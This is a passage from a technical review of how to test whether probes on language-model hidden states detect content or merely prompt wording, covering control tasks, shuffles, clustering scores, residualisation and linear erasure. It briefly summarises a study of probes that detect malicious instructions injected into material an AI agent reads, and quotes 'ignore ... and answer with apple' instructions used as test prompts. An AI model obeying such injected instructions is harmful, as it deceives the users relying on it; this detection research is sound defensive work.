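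Few studies train on some prompt templates and test on another. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) does so, but for a model that writes explanations rather than a probe. Training on three of four templates and testing on the fourth lowered the share of sound explanations from 90.0% to 82.4%. The closest parallel in brain imaging is training on data from one sense and testing on data from another. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* tested whether the brain's representation of a rule carried over between sight and hearing and, as the title indicates, found that the coding depended on the sense.

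Researchers should report results for each held-out wording, because an average can hide large differences. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation, but 0.25 to 0.30 across 29 held-out datasets. Separately trained probes may also produce scores on different scales, which is a possible problem with Fomin's combined AUROC. One neural-network probe in *Latent Undertow* averaged 0.844 within datasets but 0.747 when the researchers pooled its scores.

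### Text classifiers and the embedding layer

A classifier that sees only the opening, the ending or the length of the prompt should be at chance here, because the design balances the first two and fixes the third. A classifier that counts digits could be perfect by giving "3" a weight of 3, "4" a weight of 4, and so on, then picking the answer nearest to the total. This would show that a probe could do the addition itself, the same objection that Sun and colleagues had to answer. It would not show that the model fails to represent the answer, since the digits determine the answer and any correct method will agree with the count.

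The researcher can block this route by having the probe classify the answer as odd or even. Together, the even sums 3+5 and 4+4 contain one 3, one 5 and two 4s, and so do the odd sums 3+4 and 5+4. A digit counter gives both pairs the same total score whatever weights it uses, so it can't put both even sums above a threshold and both odd sums below it.

*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) compared two labels in Gemma 3 1B. The first was whether an adjective was positive or negative. No adjective appeared in both training and testing, but a probe on the embeddings, before the model had processed anything, classified every held-out prompt correctly. Because similar words have similar embeddings, separating the vocabulary had not removed the shortcut. The second label added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative.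 Neither the adjective alone nor the "not" alone predicts this label. The probe scored exactly 50% on the embeddings and reached 100% by layer 8.

The embedding test depends on how activations are pooled. Leung averaged over tokens, so the embedding layer contained information about every word. Kisako and colleagues used only the last token, whose embedding contains no information about earlier words, so a probe for the answer will be at chance at that layer whatever later layers encode. The average embedding of the whole prompt is a better comparison in that case, though even a low score on it doesn't rule out shortcuts in later layers.

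Text classifiers are most useful when the researcher tests them on the same prompts as the probe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. In familiar applications, a classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's length and position had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, almost as high as the probes. On pairs of conversations that differed only in the injected text, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.65 to 0.75, while the probes had median AUROCs of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. The classifier's high score on the standard test showed that the test was too easy, but the results on matched pairs showed that the probes also detected something besides length and position.

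A probe's advantage can also shrink on harder data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency scored 0.141 higher than a baseline on agreement with human grades for familiar collections of learners' texts, but only 0.043 higher for new collections.

A text classifier and a concept direction may not be comparable. Noël's word-count classifier was trained on labels from the test dataset, whereas the evaluation directions came from other prompts. Noël therefore treats the classifier's near-perfect score as evidence about the dataset, not as a fair comparison with the directions. Length alone had an AUROC of only 0.595 on the same data. When length does predict the label, a researcher should also try nonlinear baselines, as *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does. In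 that paper, prompt length predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the hidden states, and three nonlinear models given only the length scored well below the hidden-state probe.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word in a text. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Selectivity is the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

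| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe could memorise far more. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

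An equivalent control task for the arithmetic study would give each of the 20 sums a random answer and use it in all 18 versions. If the researcher splits the prompts at random, a linear probe may well learn these labels, since it has thousands of weights and only 20 sums to distinguish. High accuracy on the control task would show that, with this split, a probe could score well on the real answers by memorising the sums, even if the activations didn't represent the answers. If the researcher holds out whole sums, nothing in the training set predicts their random labels, so accuracy on the control task should fall to chance.

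*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. The objection matters less for the sums, because their answers don't depend on context either.

High selectivity does not rule out a confound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But Leung's adjective probe reached a selectivity of up to 0.73 on a task that the embeddings alone could solve. That figure also implies that the control probe was only about 27% accurate on a two-way choice, well below chance, so a single shuffle can be misleading. Noël used twenty shuffles, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.515 with a standard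 deviation of 0.046.

Shuffling also provides a significance test, provided that it respects the groups. The researcher shuffles the answers among the 20 sums, gives all 18 versions of a sum the same new label, and repeats the training and testing each time. Shuffling the 360 labels separately would treat the versions as independent. If a probe gives every version of a sum the same answer, there are really only 20 results. The standard deviation of its accuracy under guessing is then about 10 percentage points, compared with 2 for 360 independent prompts. An accuracy of 35% would be more than four standard deviations above chance by the second calculation but only one by the first. (Keeping the mirrored pairs together makes the correct test a little stricter.)

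Confidence intervals also need to account for which answers share a question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resamples questions instead of individual answers, because several answers to the same question are not independent. Adding more versions of each sum therefore can't make up for having few sums.

When a nuisance feature is correlated with the label, shuffling all the labels breaks that correlation along with the one being studied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether inserting a state into another run of the model will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so one control shuffles labels only among states from the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position the same.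 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position alone doesn't explain their scores. Similarly, when template and answer are correlated in a set of prompts, a researcher can shuffle the answers within each template.

### Scoring clusters against every label

Researchers often colour cluster plots only by the concept under study, but they should also compare the clusters with the prompts' wording and ending. For example, k-means with four clusters might put all 120 prompts ending in "=" in one cluster, put all 120 ending in "?" in another, and split those ending in ":" into two clusters of 60, each with three of the six wordings.

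The Rand index compares two groupings of prompts by the share of pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. The 360 prompts form 64,620 pairs, and the clusters and the answers agree on 39,420 of them, or 61%. Every cluster contains the four answers in equal numbers, so a Rand index of 61% here does not show that the clusters partly recover the answers.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for agreement by chance:

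ARI = (*P* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*P* is the number of pairs of prompts that share a group in both groupings. *E* is the number expected if the prompts were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes. *M* is the average of the number of pairs that share a group in each grouping. That number is 17,820 for the clusters and differs for each label. The index is 1 for identical groupings, averages 0 for random ones and can be slightly negative.

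| Label | Pairs with the same label | *P* | *E* | *M* | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 21,420 | 17,820 | 5,907 | 19,620 | 0.87 |
| Wording | 10,620 | 3,420 | 2,929 | 14,220 | 0.04 |
| Answer | 16,020 | 4,320 | 4,418 | 16,920 | −0.01 |

The clusters clearly follow the ending. The low score for wording is misleading, because wording fully determines how the ":" prompts divide. Among those 120 prompts alone, the index for wording is 0.32, and it can't reach 1 because two clusters can't match six wordings. The researcher should therefore repeat the clustering within each ending and with different numbers of clusters. Choosing four clusters because there are four answers favours the hypothesis under test.

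*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the adjusted Rand index differently, to check whether k-means gives the same clusters from different random starts. It also trains linear classifiers on the same hidden states to find information about emotion that the clusters miss. An index of −0.01 for the answer should also be followed up with a linear classifier, because the hidden states may contain information about the answer that the clusters miss.

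### Dividing up the squared distance

Variance shares measure how strong each factor is, even when it doesn't determine the clusters. The researcher calculates each prompt's squared distance from the overall mean and averages over all prompts. In a balanced crossed design, this average splits exactly into parts for the sum, the wording, the ending and their interactions. Each of the first three parts is the average squared distance of that factor's group means from the overall mean.

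Suppose the average squared distance over all prompts is 100, and the means for the three endings have squared distances of 60, 36 and 48. These three average 48, so the ending accounts for 48% of the total. If the wording accounts for 20% and the sum for 14%, the interactions account for the remaining 18%.

The part for the sum divides into differences among the four answers and differences among sums with the same answer. Raw shares are hard to compare because the factors have different numbers of levels, so the table also gives the shares expected if the 360 hidden states were random vectors.

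| Part | Invented share | Independent differences | Share expected from random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 48% | 2 | 0.6% |
| Wording | 20% | 5 | 1.4% |
| Answer | 6% | 3 | 0.8% |
| Sums with the same answer | 8% | 16 | 4.5% |
| Interactions | 18% | 333 | 92.8% |

The answer accounts for only 6%, but this is more than the 2.2% (14% × 3/19) expected if the researcher shuffled the answers among the 20 sums. The grouped shuffles show how often chance alone produces a share as large as 6%. Even if that is rare, the second number could explain the result, because it partly predicts the answer.

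Only some interactions matter for the claim. If "Tell me" has an unusual effect before a question mark regardless of the sum, the direction for the answer doesn't change. An interaction between sum and ending is more serious because it can change that direction from one ending to another. Researchers should therefore report the interactions separately, although some studies combine them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) has only one interaction to report, between task and token, and uses its small share as evidence that an additive model is accurate.

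Interactions can also grow during training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) divides the log-probability of a correct answer in the same way, so its results concern outputs, not activations. The share due to the interaction between fact and task rose from about 0.04 early in training to 0.10 by the end of the first stage, and to 0.21–0.23 in models with further training.

Every estimated share includes chance variation, because the means come from a limited number of prompts. Houghton and colleagues reduce this by estimating from each half of their data and taking the dot product of the two estimates, so that unrelated errors cancel on average. For the sums, the researcher could estimate each answer's effect from three wordings, then separately from the other three. The dot product would then measure only the part of the effect that both sets of wordings share.

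## Can wording be removed from the activations afterwards?

Researchers who work with existing benchmarks often can't balance the prompts in advance. They can try to correct the recorded activations instead, either by subtracting an estimate of the wording's effect or by deleting the directions that carry it. Both approaches need some prompts in which the wording changes while the content stays the same. Without such prompts, a correction also removes the content, and the model may seem never to have represented that content.

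### Subtracting template means

The simplest correction is to subtract each template's average hidden state from the hidden state of every prompt that uses that template. In the crossed toy model, the averages are (0, 3) for questions and (0, −3) for equations. Subtracting them leaves every seven at (1, 0) and every eight at (−1, 0), so PCA and k-means group the prompts by answer. If every seven is a question and every eight is an equation, the averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and all the prompts end up at (0, 0).

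The table shows the less obvious result of a partial confound. In this example, content and template agree in 90% of the prompts, so the template averages are (0.8, 3) and (−0.8, −3).

| Content, template | Share of prompts | Original | Template mean subtracted | Template effect estimated with the answer held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven, question | 45% | (1, 3) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| seven, equation | 5% | (1, −3) | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
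| eight, question | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−1.8, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| eight, equation | 45% | (−1, −3) | (−0.2, 0) | (−1, 0) |

After ordinary subtraction, most sevens are only 0.4 away from most eights, so a little noise would mix them up. The first number now also depends on the template. It was originally the same for all sevens, but now it is 0.2 for questions and 1.8 for equations.

The method in the last column avoids both problems by comparing questions with equations separately among the sevens and among the eights. A regression that includes both answer and template makes this comparison, and the researcher then subtracts only the template part. In a balanced crossed set, the two methods give the same result. If each answer has its own template, the comparison is impossible because no answer appears in more than one template.

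Subtraction removes only the average effect of a template, so any interaction between template and answer remains. Subtraction also makes prompts that share a template slightly less alike than unrelated prompts, and this side effect may explain Guda's reversal.

The training data contain no average for a new template. The researcher can average the unlabelled test prompts instead, but this works only if those prompts contain the answers in similar proportions to the training set. If the answer to every new prompt is seven, their average includes the content term for seven. Cluster normalisation, which estimates averages for groups it finds in the data, has the same weakness.

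### Regressing out measured features

Length and similar features have no fixed set of groups to average over. Residualisation handles them with a regression. Let *H* be a matrix with one hidden state per row, and let *F* be a matrix with the nuisance features of the same prompts, including a constant. The corrected activations are

*R* = *H* − *FB*, where *B* = (*F*ᵀ*F* + λ*I*)⁻¹*F*ᵀ*H*

*FB* is the part of the hidden states that the features predict. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, and a positive λ gives ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients. If the features only indicate which template each prompt uses, subtracting the ordinary least squares prediction is the same as subtracting each template's mean hidden state.

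The method is informative when the nuisance only partly predicts the label. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* used linear regression to remove prompt length from every dimension of the hidden states. The AUC for predicting whether the model's code would pass its tests fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. Linear regression can miss a curved relationship with length, but leftover length information could not explain a score of 0.842, because nonlinear models given only the length scored far lower. Longer prompts may also describe harder problems, so the drop of 0.039 may reflect lost information about difficulty rather than a confound.

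*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a larger drop for probes that use layer 8 activations from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 to detect specious methodology in sources. Because template lengths differed between subject areas, length alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.94 in one area but 0.49 in another. Projecting out a direction for length lowered the probes' average AUC across areas from 0.92 to 0.79. Much of the signal therefore didn't depend on that direction.

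### When the source is the label

Sahoo and colleagues applied residualisation to 250 questions from each of their three reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA 2.0 (deductive), ARC-Challenge (inductive) and αNLI (abductive), but the method could not be informative on this data. Regressing the activations on the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, using ridge regression, lowered the probe's accuracy at layer 32 from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

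The regression would have produced this result whatever the language model represented. Three of the regression's features indicate the source, and each source supplies only one reasoning type, so these features also identify the reasoning type. Ordinary least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every feature, so they average zero within each source and therefore within each reasoning type.

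*LEACE* (2023) proves that when all classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The proof first shows that replacing each point with the mean of its class can't increase a linear classifier's average loss. After this replacement, every point receives the same prediction because the class means are identical.

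Ridge regression leaves a small part of each source's effect in the activations. With 250 prompts per source and a penalty of λ = 1, for example, about 0.4% would remain. This remainder still combines source and reasoning type, so it doesn't make the test more informative.

The problem is easy to see in the additive model. The average hidden state for type *k* is

μₖ = *m* + *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ

where *s*ₖ is the effect of the source and *r*ₖ the effect of the reasoning. The data determine only the sum *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ. Adding any vector to *s*ₖ and subtracting it from *r*ₖ fits equally well, so the activations are compatible with an effect of source alone, reasoning alone or any mixture. Statisticians say that the two effects are not identifiable.

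The same regression also reduced the accuracy of a probe for the source benchmark to about 33.5%. The argument that Sahoo and colleagues apply to reasoning would therefore equally imply that reasoning type explains everything and the hidden states contain no separate information about format. The regression doesn't justify either this conclusion or theirs about reasoning.

The study shows that this combination of benchmarks can't support a claim about reasoning, however accurate the probe is. Format probably accounts for much of the separation, given how strongly it affects other probes, but the regression doesn't test this.

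Two of the other checks concern the number of options, which is two in αNLI and four in the other benchmarks. The probe remained nearly perfect when Sahoo and colleagues kept only the benchmarks with four options, so the option count alone doesn't explain its success. They also trained a classifier on only the option count and report an accuracy of 33.3%, which they take as evidence that the count is easy to exploit. But 33.3% is chance, and a working classifier should reach 66.7%. It would identify every abductive question from its two options and get half of the rest right by always guessing one type. The reported figure suggests an error in this check or in the recorded option counts.

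Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may have removed genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only option count and response length. Even then, a probe could remain accurate without detecting reasoning, because LogiQA and ARC would still differ in subject and vocabulary.

Adding a second deductive benchmark would not fix the regression, because the indicators for the two benchmarks add up to the indicator for deduction. The researcher would need benchmarks that each contain several types of reasoning. Without them, having several benchmarks per type would at least let the researcher test the probe on benchmarks that were not used to train it.

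*Beyond Decodability* (2026) offers a way to detect such ambiguity. Its "encoding probe" predicts activations from several features, then measures how much the error increases when the researcher drops each feature alone and all of them together. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, dropping either source or reasoning type alone would not increase the error, because the other would replace it, but dropping both would increase it a lot. The result would correctly show that the two features share an effect and that their contributions can't be separated using this data.

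### What the steering test can support

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the directions between reasoning types affect the model's behaviour. During generation, they added a multiple of the difference between two types' mean hidden states at layer 32. They did this on questions the model had got wrong, and compared the results with those of 20 random directions of the same length.

The model answered 40.0% of the questions correctly with the intended direction and an average of 31.7% with the random ones. The *p*-value of 0.286 is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), which corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well as the intended one. The smallest possible *p*-value was 1/21, or 0.048, so the intended direction had to beat all 20 random ones to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

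The test used at most 15 questions. If it used all 15, 40.0% is six correct answers and 31.7% is an average of 4.75. A success rate over 15 independent questions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderately large effect. The result is evidence against a very strong effect of this direction at this layer and strength, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. It is even weaker evidence about other ways the model might represent reasoning, because the direction combines reasoning with source. A significant effect would have been just as ambiguous, because pushing the model towards another benchmark's format might also change its answers.

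In another test, they added two directions at once, and the output became incoherent in every case, whether the directions were random or not. This suggests that the intervention was too strong to compare the directions.

Finally, Sahoo and colleagues compared the hidden states of the model's written reasoning in each response with those of short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which they interpret as evidence that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. With 750 responses, however, 42.5% would be about five standard errors above chance, so the reasoning may differ between types in ways that the descriptions capture poorly.

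### Erasing a linear subspace

Residualisation requires knowing the nuisance features of every prompt, including new ones. Linear erasure learns a single transformation that a researcher can apply to any hidden state without knowing the prompt's template.

Iterative null-space projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the nuisance. If its weight vector is *w*, the method removes that direction from each hidden state:

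*h* → *h* − *w*(*w*·*h*)/|*w*|²

A new classifier can often still predict the nuisance from other directions, so the method removes that classifier's direction too and repeats. The length correction in *Trust, but Don't Verify* resembles a single step of this process, so some length information may remain in the activations.

Repeated projection can remove much more than the nuisance. *LEACE* compares methods for erasing part of speech from the language model BERT, using 18 categories. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always choosing the most common category. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions.

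LEACE uses the theorem about equal means directly. It finds the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that gives every nuisance group the same mean:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *m*)

Here *m* is the mean hidden state, and *W* rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. *P* then picks out the directions in which the group means differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the toy model, this has the same effect as subtracting template means, because the template can be determined exactly from the second number.

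*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a simpler method that removes only the direction between two group means. In word vectors, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the iterative method did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### When the nuisance is correlated with the label

Erasing a nuisance that is correlated with the label causes the same problem as subtracting its mean. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that three conditions can't all hold when there is such a correlation: the nuisance groups have equal means over the whole dataset, they have equal means within each label, and the labels have different means. The toy table shows why. Subtraction lowers the first number of every question by 0.8 and raises that of every equation by 0.8, which gives questions and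 equations the same overall mean. But questions and equations with the same answer started with the same first number, so they are now 1.6 apart.

They measured the effect on chest X-rays. The label was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of images with a tube but 11% of those without. Classifiers for this condition are known to rely on the tube as a shortcut, much as a language model probe can rely on a template.

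He and colleagues compared LEACE with a version that estimates the tube's effect separately for images with and without pneumothorax, as in the last column of the toy table. The figures are for an image model trained on chest X-rays.

| | Original vectors | LEACE | Erasure within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| AUROC for detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

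Erasing within labels hid the tube about as well as LEACE did and preserved much more of the diagnosis. LEACE also reversed the original bias. A linear probe had detected pneumothorax more easily in patients with a tube, but after LEACE it did so more easily in patients without one.

By one measure, ordinary residualisation was worse than doing nothing. Subtracting the overall difference between images with and without a tube raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 across three image models. The same thing can happen in the toy model if the template originally shifts the second number by only 0.1 in each direction. Questions and equations with the same answer then start 0.2 apart, but subtracting the template means still moves their first numbers 1.6 apart, because that shift comes from the answers.

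Erasure within labels needs enough examples of every combination. Only about 100 X-rays per fit showed a tube without pneumothorax, which made that part of the correction unreliable. The advantage also depends on a strong correlation. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method would be impossible on Sahoo and colleagues' dataset because each reasoning type has only one source.

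### New prompts and nonlinear traces

Linear erasure guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the face photographs and then tried to recover the erased attribute in three ways:

| Classifier for the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the images used to fit the eraser | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

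The first result is automatic, so it provides no evidence that the erasure worked. The second shows estimation error, even though each fit used tens of thousands of images and the vectors had only 768 dimensions. He and colleagues show that this error grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Studies of language models often have far more dimensions than prompts. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, had 5,120 dimensions and 750 prompts. In such studies, chance performance on the fitting prompts is very weak evidence of chance performance on new ones.

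A researcher should fit the correction on the training prompts and apply it unchanged to the test prompts. Fitting it on all the prompts before cross-validation lets the test set affect the training data, which can even push accuracy below chance. If a class's residuals sum to zero over five equal folds, their average over any four folds is −1/4 of their average over the fifth, so a probe trained on the four can learn a direction that points the wrong way for the fifth. The researcher should also choose the layer and probe settings within the training folds, as in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*.

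The neural network's success shows that groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose half of one template's prompts lie at −1 on some axis and half at +1, while another template's prompts all lie at 0. Both templates have a mean of 0, but distance from zero distinguishes them perfectly. K-means with three clusters would separate the three positions. Linear erasure is therefore a weak safeguard for clustering and nonlinear probes.

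*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove such traces by training a neural network to predict the unwanted attribute, then using the network's gradients to shift each vector towards the point where the network can no longer predict it. This works against a particular kind of network but lacks the general guarantee available for linear classifiers. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

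### Directions that respond more to meaning than to paraphrase

The methods described so far need a list of nuisance features. Dasgupta and colleagues instead use examples of paraphrases and of changes in meaning to look for directions along which activations change when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does.

Their dataset has 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases, and 20 variants with a different meaning. For example, "Which language holds official status in France?" is a paraphrase of "What is the official language of France?" The variants with a different meaning include a small change, "What is the national currency of France?", and a large one, "What is the longest river in South America?" The researchers use half of the paraphrases and half of the other variants to find the directions, and the rest to test them.

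They subtract the original's final-token hidden state from that of each variant, which gives a set of difference vectors δ. For each kind of variant, they average the matrices δδᵀ to get a covariance matrix, *S*ₚ for paraphrases and *S*ₘ for changes of meaning. The variation along a direction *v* is then *v*ᵀ*S*ₚ*v* or *v*ᵀ*S*ₘ*v*, and the method looks for directions where the second is large relative to the first. These are the solutions of a generalized eigenvalue problem:

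*S*ₘ*v* = λ(*S*ₚ + ε*I*)*v*

Here λ is the ratio of the two kinds of variation, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, uses the same kind of equation to compare variation between groups with variation within them.

In the toy model, a paraphrase changes only the template, so paraphrases produce variation of 0 along the content axis and 36 along the template axis. Suppose that a change of meaning always changes the answer and also changes the template half the time. Changes of meaning then produce variation of 4 along the content axis and 18 along the template axis, so PCA on them would select the template axis. The new method selects the content axis, because with ε = 0.01 the ratio is 4/0.01 = 400 for the content axis and 18/36.01 ≈ 0.5 for the template axis.

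The researchers keep the 32 directions with the highest ratios and make them perpendicular to one another. Projecting a hidden state onto these directions gives its "invariant" part. The rest, which has more than 4,000 dimensions in most of the models, is the "nuisance" part.

### How well the separation works

Dasgupta and colleagues calculated the difference between the average hidden states of two groups with different meanings, then measured how much of that difference's squared length lay in the nuisance part. This "nuisance energy" was 1% to 2% in all nine models. For PCA directions in five of the models, it was between 26% and 73% at every layer after the embeddings.

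These figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described. Each fit uses only ten changes of meaning, so *S*ₘ can have at most ten directions with a ratio above zero. The other 22 or more of the 32 directions have a ratio of zero, and the data don't distinguish them from thousands of others. The directions with a ratio above zero also lie within the span of the original and its 20 variants, which has at most 20 dimensions. A PCA with 32 components covers that whole span, so it should capture at least as much of the difference between groups as those directions do. The large advantage over PCA must come from the zero-ratio directions or from a fit that differs from the description. Until the source of the advantage is clear, the low nuisance energy is weak evidence that the method isolates meaning.

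The interventions are more direct. Dasgupta and colleagues replaced one part of a prompt's final-token hidden state with the same part from another prompt, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Their measure, the KL divergence, is 0 if nothing changes. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Source of the replacement | Invariant part replaced | Nuisance part replaced |
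|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Changed meaning, same group | 0.360 | 0.114 |
| A different group | 0.986 | 0.072 |

As intended, replacing the invariant part with that of a paraphrase had little effect, while replacing it with that of a same-group prompt that differed in meaning had nine times the effect. This held for all nine models on variants not used in the fit.

The way the researchers chose the directions may explain part of this pattern. Changes of meaning move the hidden state further along these directions than paraphrases do, and larger movements generally affect the output more. Scaling the replacements so that they all change the hidden state by the same amount would show whether the directions matter beyond the size of the change.

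The nuisance part was less cleanly separated. Replacing it with the nuisance part of a paraphrase changed the output more than replacing the invariant part did, and taking the replacement from a prompt whose meaning had been changed had about the same effect. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the nuisance part probably still contains some meaning. Strangely, the effect was smallest when the replacement came from a different group, although an unrelated prompt should differ more in wording too.

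With so few paraphrases, a direction can also look invariant when it isn't. Ten paraphrases reveal at most ten directions of wording in a space of about 4,096 dimensions. The estimated variation from paraphrasing is zero along any direction at right angles to those ten, so the method can't penalise a wording effect there that a new paraphrase would reveal. A direction that responds only to topic words could also look invariant, because the paraphrases often keep key words such as "France" and "official", while the changes of meaning replace some of them.

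Each fit also applies only near one original sentence, whereas a study of many prompts needs one set of directions for all of them. The crossed arithmetic set could provide it by combining differences between wordings of the same sum with differences between sums in the same wording. Its 20 sums, each in 18 versions, give 340 independent differences in wording, but the average effects of the 18 versions span at most 17 dimensions. Adding more sums would not raise that limit of 17, so the researcher would need to test the directions on wordings left out of the fit.

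## When is wording part of what the model computes?

Balancing, subtracting and erasing all treat wording as something to remove. One objection is that this assumes wording doesn't affect the model's computation. "What is 3+4?" and "3+4=" have the same correct answer, but a model may process them differently. If it gives different answers, the difference between the hidden states could be part of the cause, and a correction that removes that difference would hide it.

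### How much paraphrasing changes answers

Paraphrasing had large effects on older models. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword problems from GSM8K and then attempt each version 40 times. It solved one problem in 5% of attempts with the original wording and in 100% with the new wording. Of the paraphrases, 11.7% raised the success rate by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. With 40 attempts per version, chance would produce a change that large in at most about 3% of problems. The researchers describe the paraphrases as only approximately equivalent, however, so some may have altered the problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats.

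Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. One language model reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, and another discarded versions whose answer had changed. These are some of the results for GSM8K:

| Model | Correct with every wording | Correct with the original wording | Correct with at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
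| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |

The gap between the outer columns overstates the effect of a typical rewording, because adding versions can only widen it. If each of 13 rewordings independently made 7% of Phi-4's correct answers wrong, only 39% would stay correct under all 13, close to the 41% observed.

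The type of rewording also matters. Across all models and benchmarks, adding whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, while recasting the problem as a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. But no person checked that the rewordings kept the meaning. Thakur and colleagues print part of one such series, about the combined thickness of four books, which contains questions but no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which is correct if the full version also lacks the measurements.

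Newer models can also be sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's outputs are, compared its standard prompt with five rewordings. The rankings of models under different wordings had a median correlation of 0.75. Mistral Large 4's average score was 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings.

Other tests found little effect from rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts and found no statistically reliable change in four models' decisions about what to deal with first. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five versions of the system prompt and found that they changed a small Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems only modestly. But such averages can hide changes in individual answers, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

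### Paraphrases, framings and new tasks

Whether a difference between hidden states is a nuisance depends partly on the task the new wording gives the model. The table shows three changes to the prompt "Which is 3+4, 7 or 8?"

| New prompt | Correct response | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose the value of 3+4: 7 or 8." | 7 | Paraphrase |
| "Which is not 3+4, 7 or 8?" | 8 | New framing that depends on the same fact |
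| "Ignore the sum and answer with apple." | apple | New task that doesn't need the sum |

In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small neural-network probes to read sums from Qwen-72B's hidden states at the plus and equals signs. To change the task, they inserted "Ignore the following formula and answer with apple." before some formulas. The probes' best accuracy in the first ten layers stayed the same, but their accuracy in later layers fell considerably. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early layers process the arithmetic whatever the task, while processing in the later layers depends on the task.

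The drop in later layers fits this account, since the model no longer needed the sum. The early result is harder to interpret because, as with Sun and colleagues' probes, the probe might do the addition itself. Neither result shows that a paraphrase would weaken the model's representation of the sum. But a crossed design that mixes "Calculate 3+4" with instructions not to calculate could produce an interaction between template and sum that comes from the difference in task rather than phrasing.

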